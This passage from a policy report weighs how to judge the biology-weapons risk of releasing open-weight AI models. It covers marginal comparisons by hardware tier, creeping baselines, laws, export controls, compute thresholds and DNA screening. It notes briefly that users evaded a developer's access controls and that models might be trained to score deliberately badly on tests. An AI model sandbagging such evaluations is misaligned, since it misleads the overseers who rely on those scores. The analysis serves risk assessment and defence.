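In this table, gpt-oss-120b scores below o3 on every test. The paper's text instead puts gpt-oss-120b one point ahead on tacit knowledge, while OpenAI's model card puts o3 first, but the two models are about equal on that test either way. The largest gap is 11 points, on ProtocolQA, where the median expert scores 42%. METR considered ProtocolQA especially important because o3 had already passed the expert baselines on the other three biology tests OpenAI used to assess it, but not on this one. On TroubleshootingBench, all the models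 scored below 36.4%, the 80th percentile score for experts.

These results support OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss-120b was below High, if one accepts OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3. SecureBio's tests separated the models less clearly. The worst-case versions of gpt-oss-120b did about as well as o3 on average, although SecureBio found o3 more reliable and thorough in its wider assessment.

The comparison with open models is more mixed. The worst-case version of gpt-oss-120b scored 5 points below the best open reference model on the long written questions, but 1 point above it on tacit knowledge, 4 points above on ProtocolQA, and 7 points above on TroubleshootingBench. On TroubleshootingBench, it gave about 40% more correct answers than R1, and Wallace and colleagues report that its lead over all three models was statistically significant. They concluded that the release might add a small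 amount of biology capability without significantly advancing the frontier, which fits the scores better than saying it added nothing.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that elicitation was unequal. They gave the three open models neither web search nor extra training on these tests, because they could not do the same work on every model. They argue that this mostly favoured gpt-oss, so an open model that still matched it must be as capable. For a release decision, this is the safer direction to err in, since it exaggerates what the new model adds. However, nobody knows how much of the 7-point lead on TroubleshootingBench would remain if R1 had received the same treatment.

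OpenAI began the study with R1 as the main open comparison, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when they came out. The company said the newer models confirmed that gpt-oss-120b did not significantly advance the state of the art. In the table, adding them cuts gpt-oss-120b's lead on tacit knowledge from 7 points to 1 but does not change its lead on the two troubleshooting tests, because R1 was the strongest of the three comparison models on both. The evidence that other open models had caught up therefore comes mostly from tests of knowledge and writing.

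Özcan and colleagues criticise OpenAI's approach as "based on a moving target", tied to internal frameworks and without outside oversight. The complaint about oversight is only partly right, because OpenAI invited reviewers, and METR found that the company had at least partly addressed all six of its most urgent recommendations. But METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI had to approve what METR published. OpenAI also told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High in biology but did not share them, so outsiders can't check whether the company followed its own rule. OpenAI's changing set of comparison models is harder to criticise, because leaving out Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking would have misrepresented what people could already download.

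### How the choice of tier changes the answer

The numbers in this example are fictional. A developer is deciding whether to release a model with 30 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes about 15 GB and fits on a good gaming computer.

| Model | Hardware needed | Biology score | Candidate's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate, 30 billion parameters | Personal computer | 45% | – |
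| Best open model of any size | Multi-server cluster | 48% | −3 points |
| Best open model of the same size | Personal computer | 32% | +13 points |

The candidate doesn't improve on the best open model overall, because people can already download a better one. But it scores 13 points higher than the best open model in its tier, and releasing it would give people who can't run a model on a cluster nearly the best open biology capability.

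The comparison with all open models suits users with money and technical skill. A government laboratory, a company or a well-funded group can already run the 48% model, so the candidate gives it little except lower costs. This comparison also shows whether a release raises the highest level of capability available without a closed developer's permission.

Comparing a model with others in its tier shows whether more people can use an existing capability without supervision. Cost is only part of the difference between running a model on a server and running it on a home computer, since people can rent servers by the hour. Running it at home also means that no hosting company can cut off the user. The tier comparison matters less if hosting companies don't monitor what their customers do, because moving to a home computer then doesn't reduce supervision.

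A developer could exploit the boundaries between tiers. A model that needs 33 GB of memory would just miss a 32 GB personal-computer tier, and its developer could compare it with much stronger models that need a whole server. One way to prevent this is to compare each candidate with the best open model that needs no more memory. The developer should test each model at the precision people in that tier would use, since compression can lower scores.

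The gpt-oss release resembled the fictional example, although in general ability rather than biology. Artificial Analysis, quoted by Willison (2025), ranked gpt-oss-120b below DeepSeek R1 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. But of the models available on the day gpt-oss came out, it called gpt-oss-120b the most intelligent that could run on a single H100, a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, and gpt-oss-20b the most intelligent that could run on a consumer graphics card.

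OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b only with larger open models. The smallest of them, Qwen 3 Thinking, takes about 118 GB at 4 bits, too much for one H100. OpenAI also published no matching biology tests of gpt-oss-20b. Testing the larger model was a reasonable way to check both against High, an absolute threshold, because if gpt-oss-120b is below it, the weaker gpt-oss-20b presumably is too. But those tests could not show whether gpt-oss-20b gave owners of personal computers a biology capability that no open model for their hardware had offered.

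In a more recent case, GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as Kimi K3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, while K3 has 2.8 trillion. At 4 bits, GLM-5.3 takes about 377 GB and fits on one server with eight 80 GB chips, while K3 takes 1,400 GB and does not fit. GLM-5.3 did not raise the top general-ability score among open models, but it was an advance for someone with one such server, because it scored 7 points above GLM-5.2, which has the same architecture.

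Neither comparison covers what other developers will do with the weights later. A large model that adds no new capability to its own tier today can still be used to train a better small model next year. Developers releasing a very large model should therefore also consider how far the model is ahead of the small models that others could train on its outputs.

### How the baseline creeps

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose developers agree that a new open model may score up to 3 percentage points higher than the best existing one. If the best open score starts at 40%, five releases that each use the full allowance raise it to 55% without breaking the rule.

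Wallace and colleagues warn that, under their own method, a series of releases could push open models to high or critical levels without any single large step, so developers should also consider absolute risk. The releases could come from different companies, each of which could truthfully say that it added very little.

Random error can also raise the baseline. Suppose five open models are equally capable and testers measure each one with a standard error of 5 points. On average, the highest of the five scores will be almost 6 points above the models' true level. If a developer uses that score as its baseline, a new model that is 6 points better will look about the same on average. Retesting the highest-scoring open model on new questions would correct most of this error.

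A developer or regulator could limit baseline creep in several ways. The table shows how three possible rules would treat the models in the example, which starts from a best open score of 40%. The limits are fictional too.

| Release | New score | Rise over previous best | Fixed baseline of 40%, limit of 8 points | Absolute ceiling of 50% | Review after every 6-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
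| 1 | 43% | 3 points | Allowed | Allowed | No review |
| 2 | 46% | 3 points | Allowed | Allowed | Review |
| 3 | 49% | 3 points | Blocked | Allowed | No review |
| 4 | 52% | 3 points | Blocked | Blocked | Review |
| 5 | 55% | 3 points | Blocked | Blocked | No review |

With a fixed baseline date, developers compare every candidate with the best open model available on that date. This is easy to apply because the old model remains available for retesting, but the baseline becomes less relevant every month. If another company ignores the rule and publishes a model that scores 55%, the rule still blocks one that scores 49%. Someone then has to move the date forward, and if they do that every year, the baseline rises year by year.

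An absolute ceiling stops the creep for developers who follow it. But to set one, they need to know what score corresponds to serious danger, and the laboratory evidence is too thin to show that. In the 2025 trial, novices who had AI models with strong biology scores still rarely completed the core laboratory tasks. A ceiling on a single test can also fail if the test saturates or better elicitation raises every model's score. A ceiling based on several tests and regularly checked against uplift trials would be more reliable, but it would still require much judgement.

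A review of cumulative change begins when the best open score has risen by a set amount. Experts then examine what the total increase allows people to do, so nobody has to know in advance which score is dangerous. The review needs an organisation that tracks every developer's models, since no company is responsible for the sum of everyone's releases. The reviewers also need some power to act, because publishing a report won't by itself stop further releases.

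A sensible approach would use the marginal comparison for models well below the level of concern and set an absolute ceiling for models near that level. A strict limit on marginal capability would mostly delay useful models if it were applied below the ceiling. Near the ceiling, "no worse than what is already available" is a poor reason to publish a model, because releasing the existing one may have been a mistake. Reviews of cumulative change could help decide where to set the ceiling.

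### When equals are already available

A developer who withholds a model may achieve very little if people can download an equally good one. On BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal benchmark, a single permissive open model answered nearly all of the hazardous prompts, which supports this objection to withholding. Hospitals, universities and small companies would also lose whatever advantage the withheld model had for legitimate work.

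The argument is strong only when the models are equal for the people who would misuse them. Wallace and colleagues note that models with the same scores can differ in how easy they are to run or adapt and in how often they hallucinate. They can also differ in hardware tier. In the fictional example, the developer of the 30-billion-parameter model can point to the 48% model as an equal, but the 48% model can't run on a gaming computer.

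A developer cannot argue that an equally capable model is already available if its own would be the first in its tier above a ceiling. Once a leading developer publishes such a model, those that follow can use this argument to justify releasing theirs. Restraint by the few leading developers therefore matters much more than restraint by the many others whose models arrive months later. If one of the leaders does publish, withholding a similar model protects few people, and governments and laboratories would do better to prepare for misuse of the published model.

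Some closed developers' safety policies have taken into account what other developers release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that the company's own contribution to the risk would be small.

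These clauses make an absolute threshold depend on what competitors do, so they allow the same creep. The requirement to announce an adjustment helps, because outsiders can then see that a threshold has moved and dispute the reasons. The clauses are also less dangerous for a closed model than for an open one, because a company can restore safeguards it has relaxed on its own service but can't take back published weights.

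### What developers do now

Most developers of open-weight models don't publish the evidence that a tier comparison would need. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND paper, argue that current evaluation practices were designed largely for closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" for open models, and reviewed 37 model families released from 2025 through April 2026. Only one family met all of the first four criteria, PE1 to PE4, and most met none. (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, use "proportionality" differently, for how much testing a regulator can reasonably demand under the EU's AI Act.)

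A company can have a written safety framework and still not publish an assessment. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against its own framework. They add that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In that situation, outside evaluators have to compare the models themselves once the weights are public, which is too late to change the release decision but can inform later ones.

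In August 2026, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of a dangerous capability, though in computer security rather than biology. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments during the two-week delay. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release.

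Z.ai's own test results show how much the choice of reference model matters. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. The open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 scored 32.2% and 24.4%, and the closed models Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.0% and 76.5%. GLM-5.3 was 22 points ahead of K3 and 24 points behind the best closed model. A rule that compared it only with closed models would easily have allowed its release, but almost any limit on progress over existing open models would have blocked it.

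The delay was useful mainly for testing the model and fixing some of the flaws it could find. The delay did not make the published model safe. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. In biology, two weeks would allow more testing but would be far too short to prepare a defence such as a vaccine.

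### Staged and selective release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to more people step by step. It might begin with vetted testers, then offer the model through a monitored service, and publish the weights only if neither stage reveals a serious problem. The developer can reverse the early stages, and real users may find abilities that benchmarks missed. The developer needs to decide beforehand which results would stop the process, because publishing automatically after a fixed waiting period only delays the release.

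Waiting can also change the marginal comparison without making the model safer. Suppose the fictional 30-billion-parameter candidate spends three months in testing, and during that time another company publishes a model of the same size that scores 44%. The candidate's lead within its tier falls from 13 points to 1, so a developer who considers only marginal risk could now release it. An absolute ceiling would lead to the same decision before and after the wait. A smaller shift in the marginal comparison occurred when new open models appeared during OpenAI's study of gpt-oss.

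Özcan and colleagues propose stricter conditions for more capable models and suggest that in high-stakes fields developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. This selective openness could suit biology, where a vaccine laboratory may need to run a model on confidential data and adapt it to its own work. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their most capable models for computer security, but those models stay on the companies' systems.

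Giving a verified laboratory a model's weights is riskier than giving it an account. The developer can close an account, but one stolen or leaked copy of the weights is enough to make the model public, and the chance of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each of 50 laboratories had an independent 1% chance of leaking its copy in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Before sharing weights selectively, a developer should therefore consider whether it could accept the consequences of publishing them.

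## What governments can do as capability spreads

Keeping a capable model closed delays the spread of its abilities by months. By most estimates, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four to eight months, and models that can run on a gaming computer have followed within about a year. A government that controls only closed models therefore needs a plan for what to do in those months.

### Using the delay to prepare

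Even if a capability will eventually spread, a delay gives governments and scientists time to prepare. Officials can test what the closed model lets people do and strengthen other defences before anyone can download an equally capable one. Meanwhile, vetted scientists can use the closed model to work on treatments. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Claude has designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in drug development, but Anthropic keeps such capabilities out of general access in its most capable model. Officials and scientists therefore get a head start only if the company gives them access to those capabilities.

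This argument works for defences that take months to build, but not for those that take years:

unprotected time = time to build the defence − head start − lag

A government's head start is how long it has been working on a defence when the first closed model with the dangerous ability appears. Suppose a defence takes 36 months to build, open models lag closed ones by 6 months, and the government starts work when the closed model appears. People can then download a model with the ability 30 months before the defence is ready. Doubling the lag still leaves 24 unprotected months. To finish in time with the original 6-month lag, the government would have needed a 30-month head start.

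Some of the most important defences take years to put in place. In a July 2026 post published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei called defence against a pandemic virus "a multi-year operational task in the best case", citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. RAND (2026) warns that some safeguards will take years to build and test, and that waiting until the risk is undeniable would leave a dangerous gap.

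Gathering evidence also uses up the time before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Active Site published its laboratory trial in 2026, and by the middle of that year open-weight models had roughly caught up with the closed models used in the trial. A government that waits for such results may act only after the capability has spread.

Some defences take so long to build that governments have to start on them using forecasts of what models will be able to do. They can wait for measurements before starting on quicker ones. Many of the slow defences would be useful even if the forecasts were wrong. Faster vaccine production, for example, would also help in a natural pandemic.

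### From the 2024 advice to the vetting plan

NTIA's 2024 report, produced under an executive order by President Biden, advised the US government to monitor open-weight models without restricting them. It proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it, and keep the ability to act if the risks grew. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-weight models and directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

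The government has followed the advice against restrictions more closely than the advice on monitoring. CAISI has measured how far open models trail closed ones in general ability and computer security. But in biology, its report on GLM-5.2 recorded only how readily the model answered sensitive questions.

In June 2026, another executive order led to a voluntary framework for vetting advanced models. According to three unnamed people familiar with the policy, the framework would focus on the computer security risks of the best American models and exempt open-weight ones (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). If they are right, it would not cover biology in open-weight models.

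### Laws in Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the EU market, including those of foreign developers. All developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it. Developers of open-source models are exempt from this last duty if the licence is free and open and the weights are public.

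Developers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties, with no exemption for open-source models. They must test the model for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including by ordering a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could stop further official distribution of an open-weight model but would not reach the copies people already have.

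California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and does not exempt open-weight models. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law does not set a level of danger at which developers must withhold a model.

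New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it is close to California's law in scope and duties but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours. A reporting duty is less useful for an open-weight model, since the developer may never hear about misuse on someone else's computer.

| Rule | Trigger | Main gap for biology in open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | General-purpose model on the EU market | No biology tests, and fewer duties for open-source models |
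| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Misses most small models unless the Commission designates them |
| California | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for large companies | Requires disclosure but doesn't limit release |
| New York | Close to California's | Similar to California's |
| White House vetting plan | Leading American models, voluntarily | Exempts open weights and focuses on computer security |

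### Export controls

Export controls can stop a company from providing a closed model, but no government order can switch off an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

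A US rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted published weights. The Commerce Department dropped the rule that May, just before companies would have had to comply.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are one such chokepoint, and Amodei supports controlling them because China can't make enough powerful chips to train models stronger than American ones. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) show in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that enforcement is uneven. By May, the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. In November, it issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips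 through data centres abroad.

Chip controls can delay the next very large open-weight model, but they do much less to delay a small one, which runs on an ordinary gaming graphics card and may cost little to train.

### Why computation thresholds miss small models

Lawmakers use training computation as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and because it spares small companies and universities. For language models, a standard estimate is:

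training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 represents about two operations per parameter to process each token and four to adjust the weights. The table applies the formula to three open-weight models. The figure for Kimi K3 assumes that Moonshot trained it on as many tokens as Reflection used for Beam.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
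|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, the basis of R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32.5 billion | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 23.8 trillion (assumed) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

The first two are below both thresholds. On this assumption, K3 is above the European threshold but would need almost seven times as much computation to reach California's. Reinforcement learning after the main training also counts toward the total, but it probably wouldn't add enough to reach California's threshold. California's law may therefore not cover K3, even though it was the leading open-weight model when it came out.

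OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also appears to be below the European threshold. The company reported 2.1 million hours of training on H100 chips, which is at most about 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming every chip ran at full 16-bit speed throughout. Yet in OpenAI's tests, a version trained to be as strong as possible in biology roughly matched o3 on tacit knowledge and on long written questions about biological threats.

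Distillation widens the gap because the smaller model benefits from computation another developer has already done. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples generated by R1 to train its distilled version of Qwen2.5 32B. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, generating them and training on them took about 10²¹ operations, or 0.03% of the computation used in Qwen's original training.

The EU's rules count the computation used to generate training examples, but 0.03% hardly changes the total. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The distillation in this example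 would have cost perhaps a few thousand dollars.

A fixed threshold also covers less over time. If the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every 4.6 months, as Epoch AI estimates, an ability that first requires 10²⁶ operations would require only 10²⁵ after about 15 months. The law would still cover the newest large models but would miss later small ones with the same ability.

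A compute threshold low enough to catch a dangerous small model would also catch many harmless ones. A better rule would use a compute threshold to identify large models automatically and a short biology test to identify small ones. Developers whose models scored above a set level on the test would have to do the fuller comparison with other models in the same size tier. The test would need private questions and regular updates to make it harder for developers to train a model to score well or deliberately badly.

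### The argument for open weights

In July 2026, Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of stealing American research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On July 24, a group of technology companies published a letter asking policymakers not to ban open weights. It had 25 signatories that day (Lichtenberg, 2026) and more than 270 by August 3. OpenAI and Google, which earn money from closed models, also signed.

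Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes an economic argument and a security argument for open-weight models. It argues that startups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced open model without paying frontier prices, while keeping control of their data, and that the resulting competition lowers costs for everyone. On security, the signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can examine open models for flaws. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

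Research supports part of the security argument. The data-filtering studies described earlier required researchers to retrain models and inspect the results, which closed services rarely permit. Open models have also answered legitimate biology questions that closed ones refused. However, the letter's examples of defence come from computer security, and none shows that open weights would help stop a biological attack.

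Supporters of open-weight models also cite competition with China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and wants the US government to make safer American ones a national priority. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. If the US restricted only American models, users would probably move to Chinese ones, which may have weaker safeguards. On BioTIER, the American model Beam refused nearly twice as many hazardous prompts as the Chinese model GLM-5.2, though different organisations ran the two tests.

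A safer American model would help hospitals, schools and companies that use models without modifying them. It would do little to stop someone seeking help with a weapon, who could still choose the most permissive model available.

The software developer antirez considers open weights the mildest of the AI risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading AI laboratory, while its staff test a new model or use it carelessly. He may be right about accidents, but someone could still deliberately misuse a published model.

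### Amodei's reply

Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not make anyone safer, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He supports chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

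Unlike the signatories, he doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he worried that capable models could help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while defenders would need years to respond.

The signatories and Amodei are closer than the public argument suggests. The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights once they are published, and Amodei thinks testing may show that some open models are safe. Both want targeted measures against improper distillation. They differ most on when a government may act. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release.

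Waiting for demonstrated harm is a poor standard when a release is irreversible, because the government would learn of the danger when it could no longer withdraw the model. The signatories' concern is also reasonable, since a regulator could block useful models based on test scores that are weak evidence about real laboratory work. Mandatory tests with results that outsiders can check would address both problems better than a ban or a promise not to regulate.

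Both sides also have commercial interests. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* points out that open models increase demand for Nvidia's chips. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Governments therefore have reason to prefer independent tests to either side's assurances.

### What Anthropic's monitoring found

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted five possible cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. The cases took place between December and August (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses, which some scientists do to understand pandemics. The users in all five cases had hidden their countries (Kaelber, 2026, *How to Defend Against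 AI-Designed Viruses*).

Anthropic took the cases as a sign that states it considers a concern are linked to substantial dual-use research and regularly get around its access controls. It did not present the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. The company argued that providing this kind of help safely requires checking accounts and institutions, and that developers need to keep some user data to identify misuse.

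The cases show that monitoring gives a developer more evidence than a single question about a virus, which can look like ordinary science. The developer can compare months of questions with the account's location and stated employer.

Monitoring also has limits. The users in these cases got past Anthropic's access controls before the company caught them, and nobody knows how many others it missed. A banned user can switch to an open-weight model, and a state programme can afford the servers for the largest ones. Monitoring a closed model therefore gives the most protection while that model is clearly better than anything people can download.

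### The US position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the US government had not restricted the publication of open weights. On November 24, a White House official told Reuters that the administration's long-standing policy was "strong support" for open-weight models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a proposal to make American companies disclose when they use Chinese models. This might reduce commercial dependence on China, but it would not affect anyone who misused a downloaded copy.

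Congress may take a different approach now that Democrats have won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to override only less strict state laws. A new bipartisan group of lawmakers also plans to write AI safety bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, December 2, 2026).

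For now, developers' restraint is largely voluntary. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal system for pre-release review, independent audits or incident reporting.

### Screening DNA orders

A person with a capable model still needs physical materials. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes DNA synthesis as a critical control point, because this is where a company or machine turns a digital sequence into a physical molecule. A supplier can compare the requested DNA with known hazardous sequences, which is called sequence screening. It can also check who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to order the DNA, which is called customer screening.

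Both checks work the same way whether the buyer used a closed model, an open one or none. An order also leaves a record with a name, a payment and a delivery address, while a question to a model on a home computer may leave no record outside that computer.

AI may weaken sequence screening. Many systems flag sequences that resemble known hazards, but biological design models can produce sequences that work similarly and look quite different. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists are insufficient for this reason, although it says designing new organisms was well beyond the best AI systems of the time. Customer screening depends less on recognising the sequence, so it becomes more important as design tools improve.

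The other weakness of screening is incomplete coverage. If suppliers with 90% of the market screened their orders, they would stop less than 90% of deliberate misuse, because a determined buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. The Belfer Center lists suppliers that don't screen and orders split between companies among the problems that weaken physical barriers. Laboratory machines that make DNA on site could also let buyers bypass suppliers. A government can reduce these gaps by requiring every supplier and machine maker to screen, and by giving suppliers a secure way to compare suspicious orders.

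Screening rules need other countries' cooperation, because buyers can order from abroad. But suppliers are limited in number and have staff, premises and licences that a government can inspect, so enforcing rules on them is far easier than finding every copy of a model.

### RAND's nine measures

In August 2026, RAND published a strategy that treats screening as one of nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Steph Guerra, the strategy's lead author, said in a RAND podcast (2026) that it concerns events at least ten times as large as the Covid-19 pandemic. She said no single measure would be foolproof, so each one should add an obstacle at a different stage.

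The researchers match the measures to different attackers. A person with few resources may give up if they can't get information or materials. A state or well-funded group can probably get around those barriers, so governments have to persuade it that an attack would fail or that investigators would identify the attacker. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises RAND's further point that small warning signs can form a clear pattern when companies combine them.

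The last column of this table is an assessment based on how each measure works, and does not come from RAND.

| Group of measures | Number | Examples | Effect of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open models, managed access | Much weaker once people can download an equal |
| Screening | 1 | Checks on biological products and customers | Little direct effect |
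| Deterring attacks | 3 | Early warning, attribution, rapid response | Little direct effect |
| Detecting misuse | 2 | Monitoring model use, sharing warning signs | Monitoring fails on private hardware, but sharing still helps |

Monitoring model use loses the most value as capability spreads, especially once a capable model can run on a personal computer. Sharing warning signs remains more useful because DNA suppliers, equipment sellers and laboratories can still report them.

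Managed access works for a new closed model but protects little once an equally good tool is public. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a survey of specialised biological tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Managed access can't undo those releases, but it could cover their successors.

Guerra also told Axios that legitimate scientists should have access to the most sensitive biological datasets through a tiered system. Requiring approval for access to the most hazardous new data would make it harder to undo data filtering by retraining an open model. But it would also slow science, since biologists have traditionally shared their data freely, and it would not affect data that is already public.

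Early warning, attribution and rapid response do not require anyone to control a model. Early warning means finding an unusual disease quickly, for example by testing patients or wastewater. If infections double every week, an outbreak found four weeks earlier is one-sixteenth the size. Rapid response uses that time to isolate cases and produce tests, treatments and vaccines. It would reduce the harm from an attack even if every earlier measure had failed.

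Attribution means identifying who carried out an attack. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for better methods of tracing a pathogen to a laboratory and of distinguishing natural sequences from AI-generated ones. It also proposes marking the output of biological design tools, but users of an open tool could probably disable the marking. Attribution may deter a government that fears retaliation but is less likely to deter someone who doesn't care about being caught.

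Other biosecurity groups have reached similar conclusions. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers screening, detection, attribution and response, and proposes legislation. As capable models become smaller, these defences should receive a larger share of biosecurity budgets, and work on most of them needs to start well before a dangerous model appears. However, RAND warns that several of its nine measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

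### A public series of biology scores

To time these measures well, governments need to know how capable the models in each size tier are. An evaluator could publish this information every three months by testing the three strongest open-weight models in each of the three tiers, along with a few closed models for reference. With five biology tests, the open models would require 45 sets of results per quarter, or 180 a year. That should cost far less than a laboratory trial with people, and the results would show when a new trial was worth running.

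The tests should include everyday methods, rare expert knowledge and long computer tasks, since small models probably catch up at different speeds on each. The evaluator should keep the questions private, use the same settings for every model, remove the effect of refusals and publish margins of error. On a test with 96 questions, such as WCB, the standard error for a score near 50% is about 5 points, so a 3-point change from one quarter to the next could easily be chance.

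Governments could agree in advance what they would do when a model reaches a chosen set of scores:

| First model to reach the scores | What a government could then do |
|---|---|
| Closed model | Commission a laboratory trial and give vetted defenders access |
| Open model for a cluster | Assume well-funded groups have the capability and check that all DNA suppliers screen orders |
| Open model for a single server | Agree on monitoring rules with companies that rent out servers |
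| Open model for a personal computer | Stop relying on monitoring of model use and put more into screening, detection and response |

After a few years, the series would also show how long capabilities take to move from one tier to the next. Officials could use that delay in the formula for unprotected time instead of guessing it from general benchmarks. Regulators could use the scores to update computation thresholds, and developers could use them as the reference for marginal risk. If the scores showed that small models are weak at the tasks that matter most, governments could leave those models alone with more confidence.

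A public ranking of models by biology capability could help someone choose one for misuse. General rankings are already easy to find, but they don't show which small model is best at expert virology. The evaluator could reduce the risk by publishing only the best score in each tier, several weeks late and without the model's name, while giving the full results to governments and developers.

CAISI is an obvious candidate to run the series in the United States. It already tests open-weight models, applies item response theory and works with Britain's AI Security Institute. Bettelheim and Owens describe it as a possible focal point for government reviews, which would take the place of voluntary consultations with the companies. But CAISI has not published a comparison of biology capability, and it belongs to an administration that strongly supports open weights. Its reports would be more convincing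 if a second organisation repeated the tests.

SecureBio has the most suitable tests and already publishes trends for frontier models, so it could add size tiers sooner than a new organisation could start from nothing. But it doesn't have a government's authority to request access to closed models or classified information. In a joint arrangement, SecureBio could maintain the questions, CAISI and UK AISI could run the models separately, and all three could publish the scores together.

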